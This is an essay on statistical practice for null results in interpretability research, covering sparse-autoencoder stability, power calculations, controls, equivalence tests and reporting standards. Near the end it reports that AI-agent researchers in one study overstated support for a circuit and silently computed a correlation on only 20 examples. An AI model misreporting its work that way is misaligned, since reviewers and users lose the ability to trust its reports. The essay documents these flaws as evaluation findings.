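The same two dictionaries can appear similar or very different depending on what counts as a match. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. It applied two matching rules to BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. The looser rule required only that pairing by encoder and pairing by decoder give the same partner, while the stricter rule also required both similarities to exceed 0.7.

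| Training tokens | Same partner | Same partner and similarity above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

By 25 to 50 million tokens, reconstruction was often close to the reference, so good reconstruction does not show that a dictionary has stopped changing. These figures also probably don't measure agreement between training seeds. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the latent has the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different weights.

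An average can also hide a change that shows up in the share of values above a threshold. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) compared dictionaries of two sizes. In the first layer, the average similarity was 0.94, and over 80% of latents in the smaller dictionary had a match above 0.9. In deeper layers, the average was still about 0.90, but the share with a match above 0.9 fell to 55–65%.

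Whether two latents can share a partner seems to matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues matched each latent to its nearest neighbour, and found nearly the same matches when they required one-to-one pairs. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports the average similarity, the share above 0.7, and the stricter share that also uses the encoder. Reporting all three makes comparisons with other papers easier.

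The chance level depends on the number of latents and dimensions. With 16,384 random directions in the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M, a direction's best match has a similarity of about 0.15, so Song and colleagues' 0.80 is far above chance. Their smallest artificial experiment had 16 features in eight dimensions, where one-to-one matching of random directions would give roughly 0.6, so the L1 SAE's score of 0.63 is close to chance and the TopK SAE's 0.97 is well above it.

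*PhysSAE* (2026) measures the chance level by matching two random dictionaries of the same size. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (ICML 2026) does this for every stability score it reports. After short training, reconstruction appeared to have converged, but decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of the random level. Longer training raised the similarity, but agreement on when latents fired improved more slowly.

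Random directions are a weak null baseline, because two SAEs could learn similar latents just by picking up simple structure in the text. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Hardly any of the latents were stable, so stability can distinguish trained models from random ones, which Heap and colleagues could not do with average auto-interpretability scores.

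The studies changed different things between runs, and so support different conclusions.

| What changed | Tested by | What a match shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Paulo and Belrose, Song and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues | The latent doesn't depend on one random start | Whether it is a reliable mixture of features |
| Dictionary size | Peng and colleagues | The latent survives when there is room for finer ones | Whether the model uses it |
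| Training texts | Peng and colleagues | The latent isn't specific to one collection | Whether it would recur in another model |
| Amount of data | Ghosh and colleagues | Less data is enough to learn the latent | Whether another start would give it too |

### How many runs a comparison needs

Researchers who compare two methods can calculate the number of training runs in advance. Let σ be the standard deviation of scores between runs, δ the smallest difference worth detecting and n the number of runs per method. The difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). It has to exceed 1.96 times this value to be significant at the 5% level. For that to happen in 80% of experiments, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard deviations larger. Therefore

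δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n), which gives n ≈ 15.7 σ²/δ².

This formula treats σ as known. Using the t-distribution instead, as in Chanin's audit, requires slightly more runs. For σ = 0.02, the results are as follows.

| True difference | Runs per method, by the formula | Runs per method, with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 16 | 17 |
| 0.01 | 63 | 64 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. Many papers use three runs per method, which would detect a true difference of 0.02 only about 16% of the time. With three runs, the true difference would have to be about 0.06 to be detected 80% of the time.

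The estimate of σ is uncertain. Chanin describes three training seeds as the minimum for separating differences between methods from differences between runs, and warns that the results are imprecise. If five pilot runs have a standard deviation of 0.02, the 95% confidence interval for σ is about 0.012 to 0.057. If σ were 0.057, the study would need about eight times as many runs as it would if σ were 0.02.

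Researchers can sometimes save runs by giving both methods the same starting weights and data order. If this makes their scores correlate at 0.5, about ten matched pairs are enough to detect a difference of 0.02, compared with 17 runs per method without matching. Matching saves no runs if the scores are uncorrelated.

Consistency scores need extra care because each one compares two runs. Paulo and Belrose's nine SAEs form 36 pairs, which are not independent because one unusual SAE affects eight of them. If the differences between pairs come entirely from such unusual runs, treating the pairs as independent makes the standard error about three times too small. Leaving out one run and all its pairs at a time and recalculating the average gives a more realistic estimate of the uncertainty.

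### Reporting the best run

For normally distributed scores, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the method's true mean, or 0.023 if the standard deviation is 0.02. If a new method and its baseline are equally good, but researchers report the best of five runs for the new method and a single run for the baseline, the new method will appear better five times out of six, because each of the six runs is equally likely to be the highest.

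Taking the best of five runs for both methods removes this advantage only if their scores vary equally. If σ is 0.02 for one method and 0.005 for the other, the more variable method gains about 0.017 more on average. Reporting every run, or the average and standard deviation, avoids the problem. Someone who needs a single dictionary can still choose the best one, but should then rescore it on new data. The new score applies only to that dictionary, so the average over all runs is still needed to describe the method.

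### Seeds as a yardstick: the attention dispute

Before SAEs, researchers had a similar dispute about attention weights, which determine how much a text classifier draws on each word. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) searched for alternative weights that left a classifier's answer almost unchanged. They often found weights very different from the originals, and argued that attention weights therefore don't explain the answer.

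Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, asked how far Jain and Wallace's alternative attention weights would have to differ from the original weights to count as surprising. They retrained the classifiers with eight random seeds and measured how much the attention weights changed. The weights changed little for film reviews, so the alternative weights were unusual. For medical records of patients without diabetes, changing the seed alone produced very different weights, which made Jain and Wallace's result there less impressive.

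The extra runs showed how much variation to expect when nobody is searching for it, though they did not settle whether attention explains a model's answers. Measuring this variation would also help anyone who claims that two dictionaries or circuits differ.

### Variance in circuit discovery

Circuit discovery usually starts from a finished network, so there may be no training seed to vary. The main source of randomness is the sample of prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) resampled their prompts with replacement 100 times and searched for a circuit using each sample. They measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 80, the index is 80/120, or 67%.

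Their circuits changed substantially when they used a different sample, paraphrased prompts, or changed how they combined scores. This is partly because an edge's measured effect varies greatly between prompts, even without approximation. Fast methods such as edge attribution patching add further error. Choosing the edges then amplifies small differences. If there is room for one more edge and two candidates score 0.101 and 0.099, a slightly different sample can reverse the choice.

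Some of this variation comes from real differences between prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that different prompt templates for the same task activated different circuits. If a dataset mixes templates, changing the mixture can therefore change the circuit found, even if the method makes no errors. The paper searches for a circuit for each template separately. Its method, CEAP, produced circuits that were about as faithful as those from EAP-IG, a popular variant of edge attribution patching, and overlapped at least as much between samples.

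*Certified Circuits* (2026) reports much higher stability for image classifiers, with an average overlap between circuits of 0.973 across 40 seeds and 100 image classes. The seed changed only the 1,000 random deletion masks that the method uses to decide which components to include. The method also abstains on borderline components, which makes agreement more likely. The result shows that 1,000 masks are enough to give a repeatable circuit for one set of images, but a new set could still give a different circuit.

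## Telling a failed method from a failed test

A null result is a test that finds no advantage or no effect where researchers looked for one. Either the method lacks the ability in question, or the test could not have detected it. Five checks, in this order, help to distinguish the two:

1. Run a positive control. Would a perfect method pass?
2. Run a negative control. Does a method that cannot work fail?
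3. Look for floor and ceiling effects, where nearly every method scores close to the minimum or maximum.
4. Calculate whether the test had the power to detect a difference worth having.
5. Change one design choice at a time and see whether the verdict holds.

The order saves effort, since nobody needs a power calculation for a test that a perfect method fails.

### Positive controls

With artificial data, researchers can build a perfect method and test it directly, as Chanin did with the perfect dictionary that scored below 11 trained SAEs on SCR. Researchers have no such dictionary for real language models, so they need another intervention that should work.

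*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) used one to check a test of SAE latents in two Pythia models. It labelled each latent with the next token that was most over-represented where the latent fired. It then ablated the latent and compared how much the model's loss rose when that token came next and when it didn't:

S = (rise for the labelled token − rise elsewhere) ÷ standard error of this difference

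A latent passed if S was above 1.96 and the loss on the labelled token rose. Of 405 latents with strong labels, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of control latents that had similar activity but different labels. The strongly labelled latents that failed may have had no specific effect on their token, or they may have had one that the test didn't detect.

The positive control was the direction in activation space that most directly raises the token's logit. Removing it should harm predictions of that token in particular. The test detected 90% of these directions in Pythia-160M. In Pythia-410M, removing them often failed to harm predictions of the corresponding token more than predictions of other tokens, so failing the test in that model is only weak evidence against a latent. Passing is still informative, because almost no control latents passed there.

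In Pythia-160M, 40% of the latents passed and none of the negative controls did. If the test detects 90% of real effects, about 0.40/0.90 = 44% of the latents have a real effect, so missed effects explain few of the failures. But the positive controls may have stronger effects than most latents. If the test detected only 60% of the latents' effects, the share would be 67%. A positive control should therefore be about as hard to detect as the effect researchers are looking for.

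### Negative controls

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* also gives an extreme example from physics of a useless method that passes. A simplified description of a physical system should make it possible to predict the description's later values from its current ones. A description that turns every state into zero does this perfectly because its value is always zero, and it passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems.

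Negative controls matter for null results because two methods can tie on a test that doesn't measure how well either one works. If a useless method scores as well as both, the tie is uninformative. One-latent probing comes close to this at some layers, where Korznikov and colleagues found that frozen SAEs score nearly as well as fully trained ones.

The best-known negative control is a fish. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to predict emotional situations, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes an equivalent check for neural networks. Researchers apply their whole method to the trained network and to B networks with random weights, and calculate

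p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) ÷ (B + 1).

If 7 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 8/101, or about 0.08. With only 20 random networks, p can reach 0.048 if none of them matches.

In one experiment, probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of the language model BERT. The probes did better than chance at every layer, but they were not significantly better than probes on random versions of BERT at any layer. BERT's activations therefore contain information about sentiment, but random layers can also pass it along, because words such as "awful" give the sentiment away. The comparison tests whether training made sentiment easier to read, and a task that depends less on individual words would test that better.

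The choice of random network also changes what the comparison tests. For a probe that located places on a map, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* kept Pythia-160M's learned token vectors and randomised only the later layers. The token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and the random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network. That was significantly below the trained model, so the trained layers contributed something.

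A negative control has to go through the whole analysis, including any selection, as *Phantom Evidence* (2026) points out. If researchers pick the best of 16,000 trained latents for each concept, they should also pick the best of 16,000 random ones. A single random latent would be too easy to beat. The opposite mistake is to pick the best of thousands of latents for the control but test the SAE on one that somebody picked by its description. That could make a good SAE look no better than chance.

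### Floors and ceilings

Methods can appear tied when their scores are near the maximum, as SAEs of very different quality did under 16-latent probing in Chanin's artificial data. If the baseline already scores 0.995, no method can beat it by more than 0.005. Scores at the minimum can also hide improvements. Most SAE responses on AxBench scored zero overall, and making one fluent but still off topic would not have raised its score.

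Researchers can usually move scores away from the limits by making the task harder or easier, for example by changing how many latents a probe may read. They can also look at each part of a combined score separately.

### Power

A test can pass every check described so far and still be too small to detect an effect. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026) describes an analysis of physiological recordings that found no effect in individual people, although its positive controls passed. A later calculation showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect. The paper warns that a negative result like this can be uninformative.

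The smallest difference that a test has an 80% chance of detecting is about 2.8 times its standard error (1.96 + 0.84, from the formula for the number of training runs). With a standard error of 0.01, that difference is 0.028, and a real advantage of 0.01 would be significant only about 17% of the time.

Medicine also had trouble telling a failed treatment from a failed test. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a 1978 review of 71 "negative" trials, only 6% of which had at least a 90% chance of detecting a 25% improvement.

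### Showing that two methods are about equal

Suppose an SAE probe scores 0.004 lower than an ordinary probe on average, with a standard error of 0.01. The difference is not significant, but this doesn't show that the probes are equally good. The 95% interval runs from −0.024 to 0.016, so the SAE probe could be clearly worse or clearly better.

An equivalence test checks whether a difference is too small to matter, since no statistical test can show that it is exactly zero. Researchers choose a margin, here ±0.01, and run two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the SAE probe is worse by 0.01 or more and one of the hypothesis that it is better by 0.01 or more. If they can reject both hypotheses at the 5% level, they count the probes as equivalent. As Lakens explains in *Equivalence Tests* (2017), this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies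 entirely inside the margin.

With a standard error of 0.003, the calculation is:

- against −0.01: (−0.004 + 0.01)/0.003 = 2.0, so p = 0.023
- against +0.01: (−0.004 − 0.01)/0.003 = −4.7, so p < 0.001

Both tests succeed. The 90% interval is −0.004 ± 1.645 × 0.003, or about −0.009 to 0.001. With a standard error of 0.01, the first test statistic falls to 0.6 (p = 0.27) and the interval runs from about −0.020 to 0.012, so the result is inconclusive.

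The ordinary test for a difference gives p = 0.18 in the precise study and p = 0.69 in the imprecise one. Someone who took a high p-value as evidence of equality would wrongly trust the imprecise study more.

Lakens distinguishes four possible outcomes, which look like this with a margin of ±0.01:

| Difference | Standard error | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.004 | 0.003 | −0.009 to 0.001 | Equivalent, with no significant difference |
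| −0.004 | 0.001 | −0.006 to −0.002 | Slightly worse, but equivalent for practical purposes |
| −0.020 | 0.003 | −0.025 to −0.015 | Worse by enough to matter |
| −0.004 | 0.010 | −0.020 to 0.012 | Inconclusive |

These intervals assume that the standard error is known precisely. If it were estimated from only five matched pairs of training runs, using the t-distribution would widen the first interval to between −0.010 and 0.002. The lower end, −0.0104 before rounding, would fall just outside the margin, so the study would no longer establish equivalence.

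Equivalence tests also need slightly more data than ordinary tests. If scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.02 and the true difference between methods is zero, an equivalence test needs 70 runs per method for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within ±0.01, according to Lakens's tables. An ordinary test needs 64 runs per method for the same chance of detecting a true difference of 0.01.

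Sometimes only one side of the margin matters. A team that prefers the SAE probe because people can inspect its latents might only need to show that it isn't much less accurate. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) calls this a non-inferiority claim, and it requires only that the interval's lower end stay above −0.01.

### Choosing the margin

Researchers should set the margin before they see the data, because a wide enough margin turns almost any null result into "equivalence". Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, suggest asking how small a result could be and still change a decision. For pain on a 100-millimetre scale, *Making 'null effects' informative* gives 9 millimetres, the point at which patients say they feel slightly better. Similarly, a company that screens 10,000 messages a day could set its margin for accuracy at 0.01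 if its staff can handle up to 100 extra mistakes a day.

The margin should also be small compared with the gap between a working method and a useless one. In Chanin's reduced probing test, the gap between a trained SAE and a random one was only 0.114, so a margin of ±0.15 would let researchers declare them equivalent.

Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis for choosing an equivalence margin use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. This makes the limits of a study explicit, but it gives small studies wide margins, so their claims of equivalence are weaker.

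*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) set its margin at ±0.4 standard deviations before the experiment. One interval ran from −0.334 to 0.139, within that margin, so the paper concluded that any effect was smaller than 0.4, without claiming that it was zero. With a margin of ±0.3, the same data would not have passed the test, because the interval extends below −0.3.

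If nobody set an equivalence margin in advance, researchers can report the narrowest one the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. For the two studies of SAE probes, those margins would be about ±0.009 and ±0.020. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats such figures as limits on how large an effect could be, not as proof of equivalence. It calls one replication inconclusive because the narrowest margin was ±0.427, even though the difference was only −0.082 standard deviations.

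### Changing one choice at a time

If changing one reasonable choice reverses a null result, the result holds only for the original choice. Researchers can vary the metric, the baseline, the dictionary or the rule for selecting latents, but should keep everything else fixed. The replies to AxBench changed several things together, so it remains unclear how much each change helped.

Networks often have backup components, so it is worth trying more than one type of intervention. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. Two components, A and B, each copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Setting either component to 0 never changes the output, because the other still copies the input. A researcher who ablated one component at a time would therefore conclude that neither matters. But setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes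 the output from 0 to 1.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tried a similar change with its SAE latents. When it activated latents where they were normally inactive, 65% had the expected effect, and 70% passed either this test or the ablation test. About a quarter of the latents failed the ablation test but passed the activation test. Some of them may have had backups. But using two tests also gives each latent two chances to pass by luck, so the control latents should get both tests too.

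### Gains on a few datasets

An average can hide real gains. Suppose an SAE probe gains 0.10 on 5 of 113 datasets and loses 0.005 on each of the others. Its average change is −0.0004, which could easily pass an equivalence test, yet the SAE would be valuable to anyone working on those five datasets.

Chance produces apparent gains too. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, consider 100 datasets on which a new method is no better than the old one. Testing each at the 5% level gives five false wins on average, and a 99.4% chance of at least one if the tests are independent. These false gains can also look large. If each measured difference has a standard error of 0.02 and the true differences are all zero, the largest gain across 113 datasets will be about 0.05 on average.

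A good method can also appear to fail in a subgroup. *Current misconception 3* (Peto, 2011) describes a trial of aspirin after suspected heart attacks. In the following month, 804 of 8,587 patients on aspirin died of vascular causes, compared with 1,016 of 8,600 patients without it. The researchers divided the patients by star sign and picked out the least promising signs. Among patients born under Libra or Gemini, 150 died with aspirin and 147 without. Peto recommends giving little weight to such results and relying mainly on the overall effect.

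Correcting for multiple tests limits false wins. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so a gain on one of 113 datasets is significant only if p < 0.05/113 ≈ 0.00044. This correction remains valid when the datasets are related, but it misses many small gains.

Fresh examples from the five winning datasets would provide a more convincing check of whether the gains there were real. To claim that SAEs help with a *kind* of task, such as detecting sarcasm, researchers need new datasets of that kind. The quiver design of Kantamneni and colleagues included a version of the fresh-data check, and the SAE probes' wins on validation data were a poor guide to where SAEs would help.

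A claim that SAEs help more with one kind of task than another needs a direct comparison of the two gains. Suppose the gain is 0.03 on sarcasm and 0.01 on grammar, each with a standard error of 0.01. Only the gain on sarcasm is significant, but the difference between the gains is not significant, at 0.02 with a standard error of 0.014. *How to report and discuss subgroup analyses in clinical practice guidelines?* requires such a comparison before doctors act on a subgroup result.

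### When to stop blaming the test

Because no test is perfect, a method's supporters could use these checks to excuse any failure by blaming the metric, the baseline or the dictionary. If they keep running new tests, the method may also pass one by chance. A useless method with a 5% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has about a 40% chance of passing at least one.

An excuse for a method's poor result deserves attention if researchers can test it. If a lack of chat data fully explained why Google DeepMind's sparse probes did badly, further training on chats should have closed the gap. It closed only about half, so the lack of chat data was only part of the reason.

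A change to the test after a null result is legitimate if three conditions hold:

- **The fault is visible without the method's score.** Examples are a perfect method that fails, a programming error or a ceiling. The mismatched answer key that Miller and colleagues corrected also qualifies, because it was a fault whichever algorithm benefited from the correction.
- **The change applies to every method.** If the SAE gets a better rule for choosing its settings, the baseline should get the same opportunity.
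- **Researchers fix the new test before running it.** If the old data suggested the change, they also need new data.

Dropping the datasets on which the method lost violates these conditions, as does widening the margin to include the result. Some journals enforce similar limits through Registered Reports, accepting a study based on its plan before anyone collects data. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, later changes to the plan must be minor and need the editor's approval, although researchers may add exploratory analyses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise exempts exploratory work from its statistical requirements, because such work is meant to suggest hypotheses.

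Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretability methods must produce claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. The same standard can apply to claims about the methods. Anyone who claims that SAE probes improve detection should name in advance the tasks where they expect a gain and the smallest gain that would matter. The evidence against the claim would be strong if a suitable test passed its controls, the scores were far from any floor or ceiling, and the whole uncertainty interval for the SAE's advantage lay below that smallest gain. This result should also hold across several dictionaries and several reasonable ways of choosing latents.

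The 113-dataset study comes fairly close to this, because Kantamneni and colleagues chose conditions in which they expected SAEs to help and found no average improvement in any of them. The result is good evidence against adding those SAE probes to a toolkit, but not against using SAEs for discovery.

DeepMind found that probes lose accuracy on SAE reconstructions. This result is harder to blame on the test, because a perfect SAE would reconstruct the activations exactly and the probes would lose no accuracy. Supporters of SAEs can reply that a better SAE would decompose activations completely, but to show this they would have to train one and run the same test.

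## Reporting a null result

Someone who trains a better SAE can rerun DeepMind's reconstruction test only if the original report describes that test fully. Readers deciding how far to trust a null result need much the same details.

### What readers need

| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The exact claim, and the proxy target that stood in for it | A failure to detect a known concept is weak evidence about discovering unknown ones |
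| The smallest effect that would have mattered, and when the researchers chose it | Without it, readers cannot tell a negligible effect from one that the study was too small to detect |
| Every metric the researchers ran | Two metrics can rank methods in opposite orders, and an omitted one may have favoured the method |
| A competitor baseline and a null baseline | A method that loses to the competitor but beats the null has learned something, even if another tool does the job better |
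| The tuning effort for each method | A method can lose because nobody found good settings for it |
| The number and type of seeds | Rescoring one dictionary many times does not show how the next dictionary would score |
| An interval for the difference | "No significant difference" can describe a precise result or a very vague one |
| Positive and negative controls | They show whether the test could detect a real effect, and whether a useless method would score as well |
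| Conditions not tried | They show where the method might still work |
| Code, dictionaries, and scores for each dataset and seed | Other people can look for errors and apply their own margin |

When no setting works, the number tried puts a rough limit on the share of all possible settings that could work. Suppose researchers try 24 settings at random and none works. If 12% of all possible settings worked, they would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one, so the true share is unlikely to be much higher than 12%. But if only 2% worked, they would have had a 62% chance of missing them all, and would have needed to try about 150 settings for a 95% chance of finding one.

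Reporting the scores for each dataset can let readers estimate the difference between two methods much more precisely. Suppose each method's scores vary across 113 datasets with a standard deviation of 0.10, mainly because some datasets are harder than others, while the difference between the methods has a standard deviation of only 0.02. If readers have only the averages and standard deviations for each method and treat the two sets of scores as independent, they would calculate a standard error of √2 × 0.10/√113 = 0.013 for the average difference. With the individual scores, they can subtract one method's score from the other's on each dataset and get a standard error of 0.02/√113 = 0.002.

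### A model report

The following report is invented, but it covers every item in the table.

> We tested whether probes on SAE latents detect angry customer messages better than logistic regression on the original activations. As a proxy, we measured AUROC on 4,800 labelled messages about 12 products that did not appear in the training data. Before scoring anything, we decided that a gain below 0.010 would not justify maintaining an SAE. Logistic regression averaged 0.912 and the SAE probes averaged 0.908, a difference of −0.004 (90% interval −0.009 to 0.001). This rules out a gain of 0.010 and lies within our equivalence margin of ±0.010. The interval reflects variation across ten runs, each with a newly trained dictionary and a new sample of 2,000 training messages shared by both probes, but not the choice of products. Accuracy differed by −0.3 percentage points (−0.9 to 0.3). The share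 of angry messages caught at a 1% false-alarm rate differed by 1.8 points (−2.5 to 6.1), which is inconclusive. SAEs with frozen random encoders scored 0.861, so the trained SAEs had learned something relevant. As a positive control, we gave the SAE probes an artificial latent designed to put them 0.010 ahead, and we measured a gain of 0.011 (0.006 to 0.016) with the same analysis. We tried 24 settings for each type of probe on the same 500 validation messages. Tuning raised the SAE probes from 0.893 to 0.908 and logistic regression from 0.909 to 0.912. We also compared three levels of sparsity, with one dictionary each, and kept the best. The SAE probes did better on 4 of the 12 products, by at most 0.013, but we have not retested those products on new messages. We used one language model, one layer, one SAE design and only English messages. We did not test whether SAEs can reveal unexpected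 causes of complaints. Our code, our dictionaries and the scores for every product and run are public.

Readers with different needs can use the same report. A company that already runs logistic regression has no reason to switch. Another company might prefer SAE probes because its staff can inspect the latents, and might accept a loss of up to 0.005. The result is inconclusive for that company because the interval extends to a loss of 0.009. The company could not have worked this out from "SAE probes were no better (p = 0.19)", which describes the same data.

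### Conference checklists

NeurIPS (2026), a major machine-learning conference, requires authors to complete a checklist about their paper and rejects papers without one before review. Authors must state whether they report their settings and how they chose them, and whether they give error bars and explain which source of variation these cover. Another item covers the compute used for experiments that the paper leaves out, including failed ones.

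Authors may answer "no" to any question on the checklist if they give a short reason, such as that error bars would have taken too much compute, and a "no" is generally not grounds for rejection. The checklist also has no question about the smallest effect that would matter, null baselines, or whether each method got a similar amount of tuning.

ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist*, which covers research on language processing, goes further on tuning. Under it, authors should report the results of their searches for good settings even if they stopped a search early or it didn't lead to their best result. They should also state whether a score is from a single run, an average or the best of several runs. The *Reproducibility Checklist* for NAACL 2021, a language-processing conference, was more specific, with items for the exact number of training and evaluation runs and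 the range searched for each setting.

ACL Rolling Review rejects papers whose authors systematically fail to answer its checklist, but like NeurIPS it accepts a justified "no". Both checklists therefore require authors to disclose what they did, but not to run more seeds or tune a baseline properly. They also apply only to papers submitted to these venues, and many interpretability results first appear as preprints or online posts.

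### Preregistration and places to publish

Journals accept registered reports before anyone collects data, so a null result does not prevent publication. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) describes this as a useful way to publish more null findings in psychology. It argues that the early feedback should also appeal to machine-learning researchers, because their experiments are increasingly expensive. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) had proposed a similar process but conceded that it would not suit every paper, mostly because good reviewers are scarce.

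Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, reported that preregistration had not caught on in machine learning despite a dedicated NeurIPS workshop, and attributed this partly to the field's fast pace. They suggested that reviewers first judge the idea and experimental setup without seeing any results, and check the full paper later. This would make reviewers less likely to reject a paper for its null result. Unlike a registered report, however, it would not stop researchers from changing the analysis to suit the data, because they could already have finished their experiments before the first review.

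In 2026, NeurIPS began asking authors submitting to its main track to choose a contribution type, and one option is "Negative Results". Papers mainly about an evaluation may fit better in its separate track for evaluations and datasets, even if their results are negative.

The NeurIPS guidelines set a high standard for the new category. Authors have to analyse the result in depth, not just report that an experiment didn't turn out as hoped, but they don't have to offer a solution. The result also has to contradict a popular belief and change how people approach an important question. Evidence that a widely used method adds nothing could qualify, but a careful finding that a new SAE variant is no better than the previous one probably would not, although it would save other teams from repeating the work.

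Favouring surprising null results also has a statistical drawback. Suppose a test detects a working method 80% of the time and wrongly passes a useless one 5% of the time. If experts have good reason to think a method is 80% likely to work, and the test finds nothing, the probability that the method works after all is

(0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 46%.

If researchers had thought the method only 20% likely to work, the same null result would leave a 5% chance that it works. Surprising null results are therefore more likely to be false negatives and need especially good controls.

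Karl and colleagues also list some smaller venues. In 2024, two workshops were active: "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!" at NeurIPS and one on insights from negative results in language processing. A journal for negative results had published little in recent years, and nobody had followed up a 2011 special issue.

### Proposals for interpretability

Interpretability seems to have no binding reporting standard of its own. In their survey of the field, Barez and colleagues call the lack of standardised evaluation a persistent problem. They warn that papers often report carefully selected examples and may leave out negative results, failure cases and coverage statistics.

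Coverage is the share of inputs on which a proposed explanation makes a meaningful difference. Suppose ablating a component noticeably changes a model's answers on 30 of 100 prompts. Its coverage is 30%, even if a few extreme prompts make the average effect look large.

Barez and colleagues propose a protocol whose last step is to report five kinds of evidence, including stability across seeds, as well as failure cases, unexplained behaviours and comparisons with baselines. They acknowledge that the full protocol could be too expensive for large studies and that its thresholds, such as the one for a meaningful effect, may be arbitrary. No conference or journal enforces the protocol.

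Software could check some of this. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, a set of AI agents that read an interpretability project, run its code and complete a checklist. They tried it on 30 projects, 20 produced by AI agents and 10 by human researchers. Human reviewers using the same checklist found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and flagged another 51 that the reviewers had not.

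Many of the problems matter for judging null results:

- The most common inconsistency was a lack of error bars, intervals or statistical tests.
- One AI-written report concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its circuit, although the circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance.
- In another project, the AI researcher had calculated a correlation from only the first 20 examples without mentioning it. The full dataset gave 0.72 instead of 0.66.
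- One human-written project had no code for two of the analyses in its paper.

When Bai and colleagues tested versions of the tool that could not run the code, agreement with the human reviewers fell from above 80% to about 45%.

The 51 extra problems are weaker evidence that the tool is more thorough than people. Only one person reviewed each project, while the tool ran three times and a problem counted if any run flagged it. Some disagreements were also about interpretation, such as whether repeated blocks of code were redundant. The reviewers rated the tool's judgements above 4.7 out of 5, which suggests most were reasonable, but all three reviewers co-wrote the paper.

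The checklist would also need changes before being used on null results. One item requires reported effects to have a "clearly non-trivial magnitude", so an accurate report of a negligible effect could fail it. A better item for null results would require the interval to exclude every effect large enough to matter.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for documenting tests of AI models in general. Because researchers rarely fill in new forms, the system automatically collects existing records and shows readers what is missing. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the records lacked at least one detail needed to rerun the test, such as the maximum length of the model's answers. The typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the recommended documentation.

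None of the benchmarks had a link to a preregistration. This may partly be because the system's sources don't collect such links, so some tests may still have been preregistered.

Reuel and colleagues deliberately set no pass mark. A similar system for interpretability could show at a glance that a paper used one training seed or no null baseline, but it could not reveal unpublished null results.

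### Reporting all 141 results

Kendiukhov (2026), in *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, gives an unusually full account of what failed. The study asked whether two models trained on gene activity in single cells arrange genes in a biologically meaningful way. An AI system proposed hypotheses, wrote and ran the experiments, and used the results to choose what to try next. It tested 141 hypotheses over 52 rounds, with these outcomes:

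| Outcome | Approximate number of hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Negative | 70 |
| Inconclusive | 30 |
| At least leaning positive | 40 |
| Of those 40, passed their main null control | 27 |
| Of those 27, also passed the strictest control | Fewer than 15 |

The main null controls included shuffling the models' features or the labels showing which genes regulate which others. The strictest one compared each result with whichever null was hardest to beat.

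A conventional paper might have presented only the 40 promising results, or the best few. Readers would not have known that about 100 other hypotheses had failed or remained unclear, or that at least 15 hypotheses had large effects that did not survive strict controls. One of these effects was an improvement of 0.112 AUROC in detecting regulatory gene pairs. It was positive in all six groups of tests but beat its null controls in only one.

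Readers can also use the total to estimate how many hypotheses would pass by chance. If all 141 were false and each had a 5% chance of passing, about seven would pass. This estimate is rough because the AI system built later hypotheses on earlier successes and tested them on much of the same data.

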